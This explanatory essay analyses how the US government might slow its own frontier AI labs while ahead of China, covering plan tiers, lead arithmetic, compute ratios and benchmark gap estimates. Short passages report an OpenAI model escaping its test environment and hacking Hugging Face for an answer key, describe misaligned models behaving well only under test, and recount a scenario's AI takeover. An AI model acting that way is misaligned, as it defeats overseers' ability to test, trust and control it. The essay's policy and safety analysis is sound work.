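# Slowing AI from a national lead: one government holding back its own frontier labs

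## What does it mean for one government to slow AI while it is ahead?

Companies in the United States build the most capable AI models, and their Chinese competitors are some months behind. In a government-led slowdown, the American government would require its own companies to develop new models more slowly, without waiting for an agreement with China, and the companies would use the time to make their systems safe. If China needs a year to match the best American models, American companies could give up several months of that lead and still be ahead.

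### Frontier labs and the intelligence explosion

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They train their models in data centres full of specialised chips and sell access to the models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated in July 2026 that the labs put perhaps half of their compute (chips and data-centre capacity) into research and training (80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*).

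AI models already do some AI research. If they came to do nearly all of it, each generation could build its successor faster than people could, and progress would speed up with each generation. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, gives the scenario's timeline if nobody slows down. AI automates coding in early 2030, and AI software research then runs at five times its present speed. By late 2030, AI systems outperform top human experts and the research runs at 250 times its present speed. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, arrives in early 2031, when the research runs at 10,000 times its present speed. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects faster progress, and puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research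 by the end of 2028 at 50%.

The fear is that people would lose control of such systems. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, and an AI takeover would mean misaligned systems gaining lasting control over human affairs. Kokotajlo thinks a takeover is more likely than not if the race continues as it is. His main reason is that misalignment could stay hidden. A misaligned model that can recognise a test could behave well until it no longer had to, so good test results would be weak evidence that a model is aligned. He also cites a recent incident in which an OpenAI model exploited unknown software flaws to escape its test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key.

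Many informed people do not share this fear. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee on the "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and those who, like Lee, do not. For people who agree with Lee, most of the case for a slowdown no longer applies.

For those who do worry, a race is the worst setting for fixing the problem, because safety work takes time. Developers may have to stop several times, reassess, and restart training with a different design. Safer designs may also need more compute, which means longer training runs. Kokotajlo expects all this to take more than a year and considers three months absurd. But a company that stops to do the work gives its competitors a chance to pass it. *AI 2040* expects the winner of the race to have little lead, and does not expect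 it to slow down alone.

### The four parts of the plan

A government-led slowdown starts from a lead, usually measured as the months a rival would need to match the leader's best AI. Ambitious versions of the plan assume a lead of a year or more. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts the current American lead in raw capability at about four to eight months.

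The plan also requires a government that can make its own labs slow down. The gap between American companies is smaller than the gap between America and China, so a lab that slows down alone mostly helps its American competitors. In 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-writers guessed that the top lab would be three to nine months ahead of the others. Hamamoto reports that they later put the actual figure closer to zero to two months. With a lead that small, one company has almost no time to slow down before others catch up, while a government that holds back every American lab at once can use the whole national lead.

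The government also has to choose when to slow. In *Against SURA* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write both of the AI Futures Project's big scenarios, argues for waiting. He says a lead is worth most at the last moment, because researchers can then study and use AIs on the edge of superintelligence. He calls this dangerous and says it would require getting many subtle points right. Slowing earlier avoids some of that danger, but researchers would have weaker systems to learn from and get less help from them.

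The slowdown also has to include safety work, because an idle pause would only postpone the same risks. This work includes alignment research and control, which means containing and monitoring systems that nobody yet trusts. Most versions of the plan rely on AI systems to do much of the research, which is necessary because a lead provides so little time. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers working alone would solve alignment in a decade. He finds it plausible that a very large number of fast, human-level AI researchers could do it in a few years, provided that those AIs were honest.

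### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is an early detailed story of the idea. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research, and has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company presses on. A misaligned AI oversees a huge build-up of robot factories, and once it has enough robots, it kills everyone with a bioweapon.

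TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025) summarises the "slowdown" ending. The American government centralises compute using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and brings outside overseers into OpenBrain. The company switches to designs that preserve the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, so staff can catch misalignment as it emerges. Outside researchers join the alignment effort, which succeeds in producing a superintelligence aligned with an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials.

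The story is weak evidence that such a plan would work. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They said neither ending was a recommendation. In thezvi's view, the slowdown ending is a "hail mary pass", in which the writers make things turn out well to show that a good outcome is possible in theory. The story still gave later writers a concrete sequence to argue about: a crisis, a government that steps in, a short delay, and a second attempt at alignment.

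### Tiers of plans and their changing letters

By late 2025, people in AI safety were sorting plans like this one into lettered tiers, ordered from the most political will and time to the least. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, wrote a post on such tiers that October. In December, Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research centre Constellation, described four of them in a guest post for the AI Futures Project.

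In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh ranks Plan A highest. It is an international agreement, chiefly between the United States and China, under which each side can verify that the other is not training forbidden models. In Plan B, the American government is committed but has no strong agreement. It builds a lead of at least a year, develops the most capable systems that people can still control, and then uses up the lead on automated alignment research. It works with willing AI projects and sabotages unwilling ones, including Chinese ones. Plan C has little government involvement. One or more companies that worry somewhat about alignment gather as much compute as they can, advance quickly, and slow down later. In Plan D, private labs race, and the leading company is unconcerned about the risks, though a handful of its employees work on them.

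Marsh ranks the plans in that order and has serious doubts about Plan B because of how the race might end. America might try to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems it cannot fully trust. China might see either coming and escalate, possibly to war. A late deal would also be harder to verify because both sides would have spent years producing chips as adversaries.

*AI 2040* kept the letters but changed what some of them mean. Marsh also called Plan B "burn the lead", a name the new scenario gives to Plan C. The new Plan B is "Fight China", and it is defined by sabotage, which was one of several tools in Marsh's version. Hamamoto describes a supplement to the scenario that divides Plan C in two. Plan C proper is a slowdown of at least a month by the leading lab, with no domestic regulation. "C+" is a slowdown of at least two months through domestic regulation, without sabotage.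 The scenario also adds Plan S, an indefinite shutdown.

| Descriptive name | What happens | Marsh | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified deal | The US and China slow down together and check each other | A | A |
| Sabotage plan | The US attacks Chinese AI projects to widen its lead, then spends the lead on safety | Part of B | B |
| Government-led slowdown | The US slows its own labs, with no deal and no sabotage | Part of B | C+ |
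| Company-led slowdown | A leading lab spends some of its own lead | C | C |
| Open race | Labs go at nearly full speed | D | D |
| Shutdown | States halt frontier development indefinitely | None | S |

Not everyone uses the letters as this key does, so the descriptive names are safer. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo described Plan C as government regulation modest enough that America still beats China, which is closer to C+ in this key. Alexander uses "Plan C" to cover B, C+, C and part of D.

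### How AI 2040 tells the two stories

The sabotage plan, as Hamamoto recounts it, begins with the president announcing an American-led coalition. Countries that join get access to frontier AI, and countries that refuse become adversaries. The government merges the staff, compute and algorithms of the major American labs into one project under the president's ultimate control. Other countries ask how they can verify what the project is doing and get no good answer, because the US government will not let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Cyberattacks give way to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president can only hand control to the AIs or escalate toward war. The scenario's writers say they have "complicated feelings" about this plan. It might buy more time than a slowdown without sabotage, but they worry that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

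"Burn the Lead" begins more gently, with the president promising strong regulation and spending a year in talks with company heads, China and other governments. A group of middle powers, including the UK, France, India and Japan, pushes for a deal to prevent an intelligence explosion. The talks again fail over inspections. Just before full automation, the leading American lab reluctantly pauses, and its competitors and China narrow its lead. The companies then tell the president that they can spend 20 percent of their compute on safety research and still move comfortably faster than China. AI systems go back to improving their successors, and the scenario refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for the rest.

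Its writers think this is better than an open race but still a bad plan, because a few months is too short for safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work. That judgement applies to a short lead and a late, reluctant pause by one company. It applies less to a government that prepared early and had a two-year lead, a case the scenario does not cover. The day after publication, Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead writer, acknowledged a wider gap of this kind, noting in *Plan A* that nobody had publicly gamed out the competing proposals in nearly as much depth (Larsen, 2026).

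### Domestic action first, and pacing

Interest in what America could do alone grew quickly after that. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. That month Kokotajlo said he partly regretted putting the deal with China first in *AI 2040*. Richard Ngo, a critic of the scenario, had persuaded him that it conceded too much by assuming America would regulate only if other countries did, when much of the American public already wanted regulation either way. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in favour of pacing. At the end of that month Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that the race would slow significantly if labs cut the share of their compute used for AI research from about half to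 roughly 10 percent.

Pacing means running frontier research below full speed while existing models stay in use. One AI Futures Project proposal would require labs to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research, leaving about 5 percent for making models more capable. Another would bar labs from using any model in AI research until nine months after it finished training.

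Pacing overlaps with spending the lead, but a government that spends its lead accepts that China will partly or wholly catch up, whereas one that paces its labs may keep much of the distance. Chinese labs learn a great deal from American ones by copying published ideas, stealing secret ones, and training their own models on the outputs of American models, so slower American labs would give them less to copy. This is why AI Futures Project thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American labs halted, longer than the present gap of four to eight months. It adds that China could steal superhuman models from poorly secured labs soon after they are built, so slowing down while improving security might even produce a larger lead when it matters most.

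All of this depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. The usual objection, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* attributes to Washington analysts, is that China would continue its own research and gain a dangerous strategic advantage. AI Futures Project partly concedes the point. It expects domestic pacing to gain at most a year or so if China does not slow down too, and it would want America to speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

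The two approaches also add time at different stages. A fixed limit on research compute adds most of its time early, while models are still fairly weak. AI Futures Project considers that a flaw, because an extra month is more useful later, when the risks are greater and AIs can do more of the safety research. A government could try to do both, pacing its labs early and saving its lead for the end. Early pacing might leave less of a lead to use later, but the project thinks it could leave more if American security is poor now and improves in the meantime.

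## How does a lead turn into time for safety work?

The time a lead gives for safety work depends on the size of the lead and on how fast each country moves during the slowdown. The model below is a simplified illustration and does not come from a published source.

### The arithmetic of spending a lead

Let L be America's lead, measured in months of progress at full American speed. Let s be America's speed after it slows down and f be China's speed, both as fractions of that full speed. A complete American halt is s = 0, and f = 1 means China advances as fast as American labs at full speed.

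Each month America advances by s and China by f, so the gap shrinks by f − s. If f is larger than s, the lead runs out after

L / (f − s) months.

American labs still make some progress in that time, which they could have made sooner at full speed. Subtracting it leaves the delay gained:

L(1 − s) / (f − s) months.

The table shows this calculation for a six-month lead. That is the low end of the present gap, which Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) puts at six to nine months.

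| China's speed (f) | American speed (s) | Months until the lead is gone | Months of delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 24 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Never | Half a month more each month |

If China moves at full American speed, America can delay by at most six months, however it slows down. A halt takes the six months all at once, and half speed spreads them over a year. Neither changes when China reaches any given capability, and that date sets the limit.

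If China moves at half speed, America gains 12 months by stopping completely and 18 by slowing to quarter speed. The milder slowdown gains more because American labs make six months of further progress before China draws level, and China needs an extra year to cover that ground. America could gain the same 18 months by running at full speed for six months and then stopping, which would give its researchers the more advanced models for the whole delay.

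If f is no greater than s, the lead never runs out, and the slowdown can last as long as the government wants. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a post for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) proposes that if a pause and an attempt at a deal have both failed, America should develop AI "as slowly as possible without losing to China", which means keeping s close to f.

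### How a government would lower the speed

A government cannot set s directly, so it has to restrict something that the labs use. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare caps on research compute with deployment lags, which make a lab wait some months before it uses a new model in its own research. They rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally use both, since a cap slows labs immediately and a lag has more benefit in the long run.

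A restriction can slow progress much less than it appears to. In November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a lag of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that such a lag, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would gain only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model behind that figure is slightly too pessimistic. In the arithmetic above, s can stay close to 1 even when a lab stops a conspicuous activity.

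### Copying ties the two speeds together

At present f is probably close to 1. Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that the gap between American and Chinese models has not changed much, which would mean that both countries are moving at about the same speed. But some of China's speed comes from America. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that a government should ask what the gap would be if America slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from America, which includes copying, smuggled chips and the use of American models as research tools.

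In the simple model, suppose a share h of China's speed is homegrown and the rest rises and falls with America's, so that f = h + (1 − h)s. A lead of L then gives a delay of L/h, whatever speed America chooses. If half of China's progress is homegrown, a six-month lead gives a 12-month delay. AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up with halted American labs. If the lead is four to eight months, that estimate implies a homegrown share of between one third and two thirds.

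Nobody has measured well how much each foreign release owes to American models. *America First*, an August 2026 essay, calls for such a measure. It suggests that an American slowdown might slow China too, but says this is speculation. It also notes that Chinese labs have invented several techniques that American labs now use.

The formula probably overestimates the time available in the early months of a slowdown. American models would stay on the market, and a Chinese lab six months behind would still have six months of progress to copy. China might therefore close most of the gap at its old speed and slow down only as it drew level. But copying takes time. Epoch AI points out that a lab that instantly understood a rival's new method would still need perhaps three months for a training run. A team of academics needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's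 protein-structure model. Copying also helps a follower much more with catching up than with overtaking.

### Automated research changes the speeds

The model also treats s and f as constant, which is reasonable only while the supply of compute determines the pace of research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a similar assumption. It links growth in the length of tasks AI can complete to growth in compute, and it applies only until AI can speed up progress through better software alone.

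Beyond that point, a lead of months could disappear quickly. If Chinese labs sped up fivefold, as in the first stage of automation in *AI 2040*, while American labs stood still, they would close a six-month gap in about five weeks.

The same acceleration could help the leader. If American labs automated their research six months before Chinese labs did, they might make several years' worth of progress, at today's speed, in those six months. RAND, a research organisation, describes a disagreement among analysts about whether such an advantage would last. Some expect rivals to imitate and invest until it fades, as they have with earlier technologies. Others think advanced AI could let a leader entrench its position permanently. If the second group is right, a government that plans to slow down has a more valuable lead, and more to lose if it misjudges how to use it.

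### A lead in chips

A country can also lead in compute, and a compute lead does not shrink when its labs slow down. If Chinese labs caught up tomorrow by copying, American labs would still have more chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from late 2025, estimates that a tenfold compute advantage is worth about one to two years. It also estimates that the safety laws then under discussion would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model, reducing a tenfold advantage to about 9.8. A slowdown that diverted most of the labs' research compute would be a far larger sacrifice than those laws.

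Writing for the research group Forethought, Avi Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's lead is large enough for it to slow its frontier labs. Parrack sees America's real advantage as its multiyear lead in compute, about nine to one, rather than its lead of a few months in research. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

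These two numbers imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, since 1.9 is about 3.5 to the power of 0.51. A lab that gives up three quarters of its research compute would therefore keep about half its speed.

By this reasoning, the American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's pace with about 29 percent of its own compute (1 divided by 3.5), even if the Chinese lab used all of its compute for research. That figure does not depend on the square-root rule, because equally capable labs with equal compute should move at about the same pace. Parrack also suggests that America could use twice as much compute for research as China. Under the square-root rule, America would then move about 1.4 times as fast as China, so its lead would grow, and the lab would have about 43 percent of its compute left for safety, security and customers.

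The 1.9 figure also puts the homegrown share at roughly 1/1.9, or 0.53. Without copying, the Chinese lab would move at that fraction of full American speed, and a six-month lead would provide a little over 11 months for safety work. That is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year, but both estimates are rough, so their agreement only mildly supports either one.

Parrack adds that pacing might cause little or no overall slowdown. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier lab might avoid such setbacks. This is plausible for mild pacing. A lab that loses two months a year to accidents moves at 83 percent of its nominal speed, so slowing by 15 percent and avoiding the accidents would leave it no slower overall. Halving research speed would lose far more time than avoiding accidents would save.

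Parrack also argues that even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, America could run about nine times as many, including several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. If China put half its compute into research and America spent only the same amount in total, America would have 17 times as much left for everything else. If three American labs each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would fall to 15. These ratios cover only chips. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting somewhat weaker models and putting them into factories, robots and drones faster than America can, which extra data centres would not directly counter.

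### Where the compute argument could fail

Parrack raises the possibility that China pools its compute and America does not. National totals matter less than the compute one project can use. *Why America Wins*, which AI Futures Project wrote to defend the forecasts in its *AI 2027* scenario, put America's share of the world's advanced AI chips at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. It assumed that China would gather two thirds of its share into one national project, with 10 percent of world compute, while the largest American project would have 15 to 20 percent. The American project would therefore have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, despite America's fivefold national advantage. This is partly why the scenario had China only three to six months behind.

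By the square-root rule, the American project would then be only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. Matching China's pace would take between half and two thirds of the project's compute, leaving much less for other work. The objection is weaker if the United States has nine times as much compute as China, because an American lab with a quarter of its country's compute would still have more than twice as much as all of China.

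Another danger is that America slows down and its export controls fail. In late 2025, Astral Codex Ten reported a calculation by the think tank IFP that selling advanced chips to China could reduce America's advantage in new compute from 10 to 30 times to about two. If the total advantage fell from nine times to two, and Chinese labs split the extra chips in proportion to their existing compute, a leading American lab's 3.5-fold advantage would become a deficit. The lab could not match China's pace even with all its compute, so the argument that it can keep pace and still have compute left for safety work depends heavily on the controls.

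America could also misjudge the gap and let China pull ahead by accident. While people still did most of the research, America could use its compute advantage to regain the lead. Starting from equality, labs that were 1.9 times as fast could rebuild a six-month lead in about 13 months if China stopped copying them. Automation could make recovery much harder. If Chinese labs automated first and their research became five times as fast, American labs with only the 1.9 advantage would work at well under half of China's speed. A government relying on compute to regain its lead would therefore have to know how close China was to automation, and return to full speed before China got there.

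The evidence suggests that labs can turn more compute into faster research. AI Futures Project modelled a workforce of AI researchers a thousand times larger than today's, each as good as the best human researcher, and found that progress became only 25 times as fast, because the researchers ran short of compute for experiments. Epoch AI reaches a similar view from present-day competition, guessing that distillation can make up for several-fold differences in compute but probably not a tenfold one. It adds that the capability gap could widen as AI does more of the research, even if the compute ratio stays the same, because labs with more chips can run more AI researchers. It treats this possibility as a source of uncertainty in its outlook.

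### What the time and compute would pay for

The freed compute could go to alignment experiments on the newest models, monitoring AI agents, and retraining models with safer designs. Labs could also use the time to secure their model weights, which Parrack considers urgent because theft could wipe out the lead overnight. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a company moves its staff to alignment and product work and resumes training if others do not follow. Much of the compute would serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which a lab cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises the share for customers from 19 to 51 percent. The share for research that does not advance capabilities, which includes safety research, rises from 4 to 11 percent, an increase equal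 to about a sixth of the compute taken from capability research. The share for classifiers that watch for misuse also rises by 7 points.

By the square-root rule, this lab would still do capability research at a little over half its old speed. Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to arrange something more durable, such as an international deal. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If half of China's progress is homegrown, even a five-year delay would require a lead of two and a half years.

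## How large is the American lead over China?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models about four to eight months behind the best American ones. A few estimates put the gap at only weeks or as much as a year, and analysts who count chips instead of comparing test scores describe a lead of several years. Whether a government thinks a slowdown of one to three years is possible depends heavily on which figure it believes.

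### How test scores become months

Evaluators measure the gap in months by giving American and Chinese models the same tests and checking when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's level. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this in April for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It estimated a lag of about eight months because V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about that old.

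The evaluator first has to combine results from many tests into one score. CAISI adapts a method from exam marking, item response theory, that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

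Labs release models at irregular intervals, and a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier American model's score exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to measure the gap despite this. Counting from the American model that scores just above the Chinese one makes the gap too short, and counting from the one just below makes it too long. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and compare the lines, as CAISI does in its charts.

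A trend line also lets an analyst convert a gap in benchmark points into months. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier gained 14 points per year on its index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, gives scores of 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. At 14 points per year, that five-point gap equals a little over four months.

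The frontier seems to have sped up since then. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January. That implies progress of roughly 24 points a year, so five points would amount to only two and a half months. A lead measured in months can therefore shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi makes the same point about the smaller lag, writing that "the months are denser now."

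### Estimates from 2026

Epoch AI has the longest record, covering American and Chinese models since 2023. In July CAISI repeated its exercise for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) names the American models that GLM-5.2 matched overall and in hacking, and the two lags in the table come from those models' release dates. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for open-weight models. The lowest figure in the table comes from Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, quoted in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

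| Source | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models of each country since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, all tests | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, hacking tests | About 4 months |
| The Decoder, citing UK AISI | Open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |
| thezvi | Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably about 6 |
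| China Daily, quoting Zhang | Chinese models generally | 2 to 3 months |

The think tank CNAS is less certain, estimating a lead of 3 to 12 months, according to 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the CNAS report.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, caused the sharpest disagreement. On an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, it trailed only two American models. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks and cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. A week after the release, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published hacking tests that suggested a larger gap. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The institutes also gave the models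 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models built attacks that could run any code the attacker chose in about 20 cases, while K3 built no such attacks. These results cover only hacking, but they make it hard to believe that K3 was only a couple of weeks behind overall.

The gap has not moved steadily in either direction. SCSP reads Epoch AI's chart as showing a gap of about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025, followed by 5 between Fable 5 and K3. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year. China did not, and projecting the trend forward from any of these dates would soon have proved wrong.

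### Why the estimates disagree

Chinese reports of a closing gap often give it as a percentage. China Daily cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at about 3 percent after a DeepSeek release in September, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that the Stanford AI Index found a gap of 2.7 percent. These percentages depend on where the scale begins, so a small one does not establish near-parity. On Epoch AI's index, K3 is 3 percent below Fable 5, which corresponds to the lag of two and a half to four months calculated above. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored about 126 on the index, only 23 percent below Fable 5, though hardly anyone would call the two models close.

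Many tests are also nearly solved. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a set of competition maths problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, so the test had almost no room to show a gap between them. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to compare models across several years using one fixed set.

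A country's ranking can change when the tests change. In late October, Artificial Analysis made its index harder by adding real software engineering, scientific tasks and more private questions. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth on the old version, but in early December it ranked twelfth on the new one, with 47 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. No Chinese model was in the top ten. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, considers the new version fairer because it comes closer to measuring whether a model can do complex coding and work alone for long periods. But 祁 also asks whether the timing of releases explains some of the change.

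Developers can also choose tests that favor their models. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but eight months behind on those CAISI had chosen in advance. The choice of tests matters far more than the statistical error. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro is 28 points either way, equivalent to about two weeks of progress, since American models gained about 460 points over those eight months.

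Some Chinese models may also do better on tests than in ordinary use. thezvi thinks this is probably true of K3, which he describes as "somewhat distilled", meaning that Moonshot trained it partly on other models' outputs. Epoch AI notes that distilled models may be more likely to do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose questions it could not have seen in training.

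Most estimates cover only publicly available models, which probably makes the American lead look smaller than it is. In April, Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. When CAISI tested models on building software attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. A government planning a slowdown would want to know about the models inside the labs, since its companies would be holding those back.

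Comparisons of open-weight models can instead overstate the American lead. The best open models are often Chinese, but some Chinese companies now keep their strongest models closed. Epoch AI found this year that open models lag closed ones by four months, but the best closed Chinese model could be closer to the frontier than that.

### Chips and money

Estimates of America's compute lead over China vary for several reasons. Parrack's October 2026 ratio of nine to one compares whole countries, while the ratio between leading labs is only about 3.5 to one. AI Futures Project's national estimate for 2024 was five to one. RAND's 2025 commentary puts the lead at roughly ten to one, but the shares in its chart, 77 percent and 12 percent, give only 6.4 to one. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, cites a study projecting a ratio of about 11 to one if America tightens its chip rules.

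Part of the difference depends on whether one counts the chips a country has or the chips it is producing. Anthropic reports an analysis in which Huawei, China's main AI chip company, produces 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Even if the ratio in new chips is 25 to 1, the ratio in total chips could be much smaller, because Chinese companies still have the foreign chips they bought or smuggled in earlier years.

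A tally of the chips inside China also misses some of what Chinese labs use, because they rent American chips in other countries. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A US rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to restrict Chinese labs' access to American chips overseas.

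The difference in spending is also large. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. But MiniMax and Zhipu are young companies, and the comparison leaves out richer Chinese groups such as Alibaba. Across all companies, AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese firms were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. It also estimates that compute costs Chinese firms about 60 percent more than it would without American restrictions. If American firms pay the unrestricted price, spending four times as much buys them more than six times as many chips.

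Revenue could widen this gap, because it pays for future chips. Z.ai's revenue doubled every year from 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August, which is about 300 times what Z.ai would earn in 2026 if its revenue doubled again.

### A few months, several years, or a lead still to be built

*AI 2040* predicts that the winner of an AI race will have only a small lead, and the tests mostly support that for now. Unless China slowed down too, an American slowdown of one to three years would use up the lead within the first few months. Chinese commentators treat the American debate about slowing down as a sign of weakness. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who says that fast-improving Chinese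 models have made American companies nervous. Ma predicts that no company will really slow down.

Even Chinese experts who think the gap has narrowed see weaknesses in Chinese models. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that the models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. A model would need those skills to automate AI research. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI as saying that the gap may be widening.

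The several-year lead that Parrack sees is in compute. America's nine-to-one advantage is a little over three doublings, so if China doubled its compute every year, it would take about three years to reach America's current level. But this doesn't mean America is three years ahead in AI. America has had several times China's compute for years, yet Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average.

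Anthropic's paper proposes building a larger lead. It says American models are now at least several months ahead, and that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. That would require America and its allies to close loopholes in the chip rules and stop Chinese labs from distilling American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both policies because they would hold back its competitors.

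The arithmetic makes the lower half of that range plausible. Suppose America is six months ahead today, its labs keep going at full speed, and Chinese labs lose everything they now gain by copying. Parrack's figures imply that Chinese labs would progress at about 53 percent of American speed. The lead would reach 12 months in about January 2028 and 17 months by the end of that year. For the lead to reach 24 months by then, Chinese labs would have to slow to a quarter of American speed.

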